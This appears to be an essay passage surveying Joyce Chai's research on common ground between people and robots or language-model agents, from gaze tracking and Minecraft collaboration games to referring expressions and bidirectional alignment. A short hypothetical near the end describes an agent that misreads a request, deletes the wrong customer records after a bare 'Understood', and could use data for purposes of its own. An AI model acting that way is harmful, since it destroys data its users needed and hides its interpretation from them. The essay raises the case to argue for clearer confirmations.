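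Gaze alone was an unreliable guide to which object the person had in mind. After each description, the robot collected at least 200 readings from an eye tracker. Collecting them took 7.7 seconds on average. The robot took an object as the person's choice if it had at least twice as many readings as any other. When the robot relied on gaze alone, only 60 of the 364 landmarks it chose were the objects it had just described. Fang and colleagues blame head movements, which shifted the readings to neighbouring objects, and their own rule for interpreting the data. The robot also confused people by mentioning "that object you were just looking at", because they did not always know which object that was. About half of the participants adapted by looking at objects for longer, so gaze might work better if a robot encouraged people to do this.

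The group found a similar benefit from feedback when people taught a robot actions. In She, Yang and colleagues' *Back to the Blocks World* (2014), five participants took longer to teach a robotic arm step by step than with a single instruction, but the arm generally applied what it had learned to new arrangements of blocks more successfully after the step-by-step lessons. The exception was clearing the top of a block, partly because one participant thought a step-by-step lesson had succeeded when the arm had not learned the action.

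## Later studies, and what they imply for aligning people and AI agents

The participant who wrongly thought the robotic arm had learned an action misunderstood what the robot knew, not which block was which. Chai's later research, at the University of Michigan, is mostly about misunderstandings of this kind. She and her students have studied how partners keep track of each other's knowledge and plans, first in games between people and more recently with AI agents built on language models.

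### Beliefs about a partner

In *MindCraft*, Bara, CH-Wang and Chai (2021) had pairs of people play a building game in a version of Minecraft, a video game set in a world of blocks. Each pair had to make a particular material by following a recipe for combining others. Each player saw only part of the recipe and had tools that worked on only some of the blocks, so they needed each other's help and could ask for it only by typing. In one game, a player asked how to make Soul Sand. The partner replied that they did not know how to make Black Wool, one of its ingredients. They exchanged what they knew and soon had the material they needed.

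Every 75 seconds the game paused and the players answered three questions about whether a player had made a certain material, whether a player knew how to make one, and what a player was making at that moment. The questions came in pairs, so while one player reported what they were making, the other guessed what it was. Bara and colleagues counted matching answers as common ground. This is a looser standard than Clark's, because two answers can match without either player knowing that they do. But it let the researchers follow common ground as it developed.

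Across 100 games, agreement about which materials the pair had finished stayed at around 80%, since players could see the results. Agreement about the partner's current task started at about 12% and rose to over 60%. Some of this rise may have occurred because pairs near the end of a game have few things left to make. But players had exchanged more messages before they agreed about the current task than before they disagreed, which suggests that talking helped.

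A pilot of 32 games, with only eight per condition, offers weak evidence for the same conclusion. Pairs with the same tools and the same full recipe averaged 10 exchanges per game and agreed about the current task 18% of the time. Pairs who differed in both averaged 28 exchanges and agreed 31% of the time. Bara and colleagues think that players who need more help talk more and therefore know more about what their partner is doing.

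The researchers also trained a model to take one player's place and answer the questions about the other. Its predictions about the current task were poor at the start of a game and no better at the end.

### Working out what the partner is missing

A more useful skill for an agent would be to predict which information its partner lacks. In *Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue* (2023), Bara, Ma and colleagues added 60 games and represented each recipe as a network, with a link from each ingredient to the material that requires it. Their models had to predict which links were missing from one player's part of the recipe and from the partner's.

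The models scored between 17 and 21 out of 100 on the player's own gaps, and between 71 and 75 on the partner's. (The measure, F1, combines how many of the predicted links are correct with how many of the correct links the model finds.) The partner's gaps are much easier to find because the two partial recipes together make up the whole, so anything the partner lacks must be in the part that the player can already see. A recipe with six materials has 30 possible links from one material to another, and the player's own missing links could be almost anywhere among them.

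Bara and colleagues conclude that an agent should tell its partner what the partner seems to be missing, and ask about what it doesn't know itself. The first recommendation goes further than the naming game, where a matcher helped by describing whatever was in their picture. This agent would choose what to say by estimating what its partner doesn't know.

These models predate today's language models, so their scores are a poor guide to what an agent could do now. The difference between the two tasks is more likely to hold for newer models, because it comes from how the researchers divided the recipe.

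### Agents that hold different information

Chai's group has since tested language-model agents that can act on this advice. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which two players sit on opposite sides of a simulated table and have to work out which objects belong in which of four bins. Each player has some of the clues, such as that two objects go in the same bin, and can reach only the bins on their own side. Sharing a clue or asking for one takes a turn, just as moving an object does.

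The researchers trained four versions of an agent. One could both offer clues and ask for them, one could only offer, one could only ask and answer, and one could not communicate. When two copies of the same version played together using Llama 3.1, a small open model, the silent version solved 85% of the games, compared with 59% for the version that could both offer and ask. These figures rose to 94% and 89% when extra software checked each move against the rules and the known clues. Peng and colleagues attribute the silent agent's success to repeated guessing and to patterns of moves memorised in training. The silent agent did much worse with Qwen2.5, solving only 35% of the games without the checks.

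Thirty people then played 12 games each, spread across every version of the agent. They completed 92.2% of their games with the agent that could both offer and ask, and 91.1% with the silent one, a difference of one game in 90. But the silent agent's games had nearly twice as many rejected placements (3.6 per game against 1.9), and people found its behaviour the most confusing. They also tried to talk to it about three times per game, as often as they talked to the agent that could reply.

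Comparing only success rates would therefore have missed most of the difference between the two agents. The rates were similar partly because the game rejected wrong placements, so a mistake lost the player only a turn. Guessing would be a much worse strategy for an agent that sends emails or deletes files.

The experiment also suggests that a more talkative partner is not always more helpful. The agent that could only offer clues did worst with people, completing 78% of games overall and 47% of those with eight objects. In games between agents, 69% of the clues it offered were redundant, even with the checking software. By contrast, when the NAO robot described what it saw, it told people something they could not have known. An agent that offers information without considering what its partner already knows may waste turns.

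### Whether newer models describe objects as people do

Chai's group has also returned to the task of describing an object so that a listener can find it. For *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025) had people and several vision-language models describe marked objects in 1,485 photographs. Other people then saw the photographs without the marks and tried to click on the right object. They succeeded with 92% of the spoken human descriptions and 89% of the written ones, but with only 60% of those from GPT-4o, the best of the models.

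GPT-4o could tell what the object was, but often described it in a way that also fitted nearby objects, so poor recognition was not the main reason people failed to find it. People found the object from the model's description 83% of the time when the photograph contained only one of its kind, but only 48% of the time when there were several. The descriptions were also long, and about 90% of the words in the successful ones did not help the listener.

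People relied heavily on position, as in "Eggs benedict on the left", while the models tended to list visual features. Fang's program had favoured spatial relations to make up for poor object recognition. GPT-4o recognised objects much better, but saying where the object was would still have helped its listeners.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and researchers have found ways to reduce both faults. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) trained a model with a simulated listener that predicts where a person would look as each word arrives. The average description shrank from 15.4 words to 4.0, while human listeners' success rose from 75.2% to 80.0%. The photographs and listeners differed from those of Ma and colleagues, so the 80% is not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 60%. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, Tan, Prystawski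 and colleagues found that models were much worse than people at picking out unfamiliar objects from descriptions, but improved greatly over successive trials when they had relevant context from the game.

### Two directions of alignment

In *MindCraft*, Bara and colleagues write about partners who "align their mental models", meaning that their beliefs come to match. Chai has also co-written a paper on AI alignment, which is a different matter. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reviewed 411 papers and argue that researchers often treat alignment as a one-way process, in which developers make a system's objectives match those of people. They propose a framework with two directions:

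- **Aligning AI to humans** is the familiar one. Developers and users train, steer and customise AI systems to fit what people specify.
- **Aligning humans to AI** means helping people to understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI systems. The name could suggest that people should defer to machines, but criticism is part of the definition.

Chai was one of eight advisors on a team of 24. According to the paper's list of contributions, she helped develop and revise the definitions and the part of the framework about aligning AI to humans. She also co-wrote a later version, *Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), which urges researchers to define explicitly what they mean by "alignment".

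Both directions have small-scale counterparts in Chai's earlier experiments. The robot adapted to people when it learned to rely less on its worst perceptions, and people adapted to the robot when they looked at objects for longer so that it could follow their gaze. The 2024 review does not include those experiments in its evidence, because it covers papers from 2019 onwards and excludes physical robots and image-based tasks. The argument below is an inference from the experiments, and Chai and her co-authors do not make it in either version.

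### From "got it" to AI agents

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to delete the old customer records, meaning those of customers who left more than seven years ago, but the agent takes "old" to mean created before this year. If it replies "Understood", the person can't tell how it interpreted the request. Saying that it will delete every record created before this year would let the person correct it before any harm is done.

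In the NAO experiment, people clearly put too much faith in "Got it", which supports the warning about "Understood". The experiment gave weaker evidence for the remedy of giving fuller replies.

The remedy also works only if the agent's statement accurately describes what it will do and the person notices the part that matters. NAO's software used the same match between words and objects to describe an object and to store its name, so a wrong description was a reliable sign of a wrong name. A language model may summarise a request in one step and choose its actions in later ones, and those actions can differ from the summary. Noticing the part that matters is difficult if the agent restates everything. The agent could instead state the assumptions that the person is least likely to know about, much as Bara and colleagues recommend for missing parts of a plan.

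Even if both conditions hold, agreeing on what a phrase refers to is only a small part of alignment. Shen and colleagues list several possible goals for an aligned agent, including doing what a person instructs, what the person intends, and what the person would want if rational and informed. They choose human values as the goal. Referential grounding helps mainly with instructions and intentions. An agent that knows which records the person means could still follow a harmful instruction, or use the records for some purpose of its own.

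The naming game could not reveal a problem like that, because its robot's only aim was to learn the names and the researchers had a list of the right answers. Bara and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their 2023 study, which assumes that the partners share a goal and that there is one best plan. There is no list of right answers for whether a decision is fair, and Shen and colleagues point out that different groups hold conflicting values. An agent that says what it takes "fair" to mean may reveal a disagreement, but the people involved still have to resolve it.

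### Whether a person and a robot can have common ground

In 2012, the year of the first naming-game paper, Geert-Jan Kruijff of the German research centre DFKI gave a talk called *There is no common ground in human-robot interaction*. If the title is literally true, Chai's group was attempting the impossible. Clark's definition gives this view some support, because it requires partners both to have the same information and to believe that they share it. A robot that stores a cup as colour values and coordinates arguably has no belief about the cup for the person to share.

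Kruijff does not seem to have thought the aim hopeless. Another of his papers from that year, *Achieving Common Ground under Asymmetric Agency and Social Sentience in Communication* (Kruijff, 2012), treats communication as the key to building a human-robot team's shared understanding of its mission and surroundings. The phrase "asymmetric agency" suggests that he saw the difference between humans and robots as the difficulty.

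Clark and Brennan's criterion is that understanding only has to be good enough for current purposes. If that is right, a person and a robot do not need to represent a cup in the same way. In the naming game, for instance, the director and matcher only needed the phrase "the blue cup" to identify a location.

This answer works well for tasks like naming and fetching, but how much understanding is enough depends on the task. If the director had asked the matcher to pour coffee into the blue cup, agreeing on its location would not have been enough. Partners can also be wrong about whether they understand each other well enough, as many of NAO's partners were. The criterion explains how a person and a robot could have common ground, but they still need evidence that they have it.

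### Whether better vision removes the problem

Another objection is that Chai's group was studying the flaws of old software. Current models would recognise most of the objects that the naming game's vision system got wrong. If a robot sees what a person sees, they may not need to negotiate what to call things.

Conversations between people show that this is partly right. Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025), in *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, studied 128 recordings from MapTask, an experiment in which one person guides another along a route. Each has a map that the other cannot see, and the two maps differ slightly. The researchers used GPT-5 to label what the speaker meant and what the listener understood for each of 13,077 references. When a landmark was the same on both maps, the two people unknowingly had different landmarks in mind in only 0.2% of references.

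The overall rate was 1.8%, but it reached 12% for landmarks that appeared twice on the guide's map and once on the follower's. In one example, the guide's map has two parked vans, and the guide means the upper one. The follower's map has only the lower one, so "the parked van" seems clear to the follower, who accepts it. Better eyesight would not help, because both can already see their own maps well. A person and a robot could have the same problem if one of two similar cups is hidden from the robot, however good its camera is.

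The exact rates are uncertain. One of the researchers checked 504 of GPT-5's labels and found at least one error in 5.6% of them, three times the overall rate of misunderstanding. GPT-5 could also see both maps, unlike the people talking, and it missed a case where the guide had confused the finish with the start for almost half the conversation. But the gap between 0.2% and 12% is large, and it is what one would expect from how the maps differ.

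Current models also miss some things that people see. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 image questions that people find easy, on tasks such as reading text, counting and tracking. The models tested on it had consistent weaknesses, so some perceptual mismatch remains, even if it no longer involves confusing simple objects such as a pepper and an apple.

More information about a scene can make it harder for a model to detect a misunderstanding. In *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, Li, Gatt and Poesio had models judge whether the two people in the MapTask recordings had the same landmark in mind. Qwen3-VL-8B detected 68% of the cases where they did not when it had only the transcript, but 52% when it also had both maps, although its overall accuracy rose from 61% to 74%. It tended to judge that the two people understood each other when a landmark was on both maps. Written descriptions of the maps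 had almost the same effect, so the cause was the information about the scene and not the images themselves. The researchers tested only small open models, with at most 12 billion parameters, and not all of them showed this tendency clearly.
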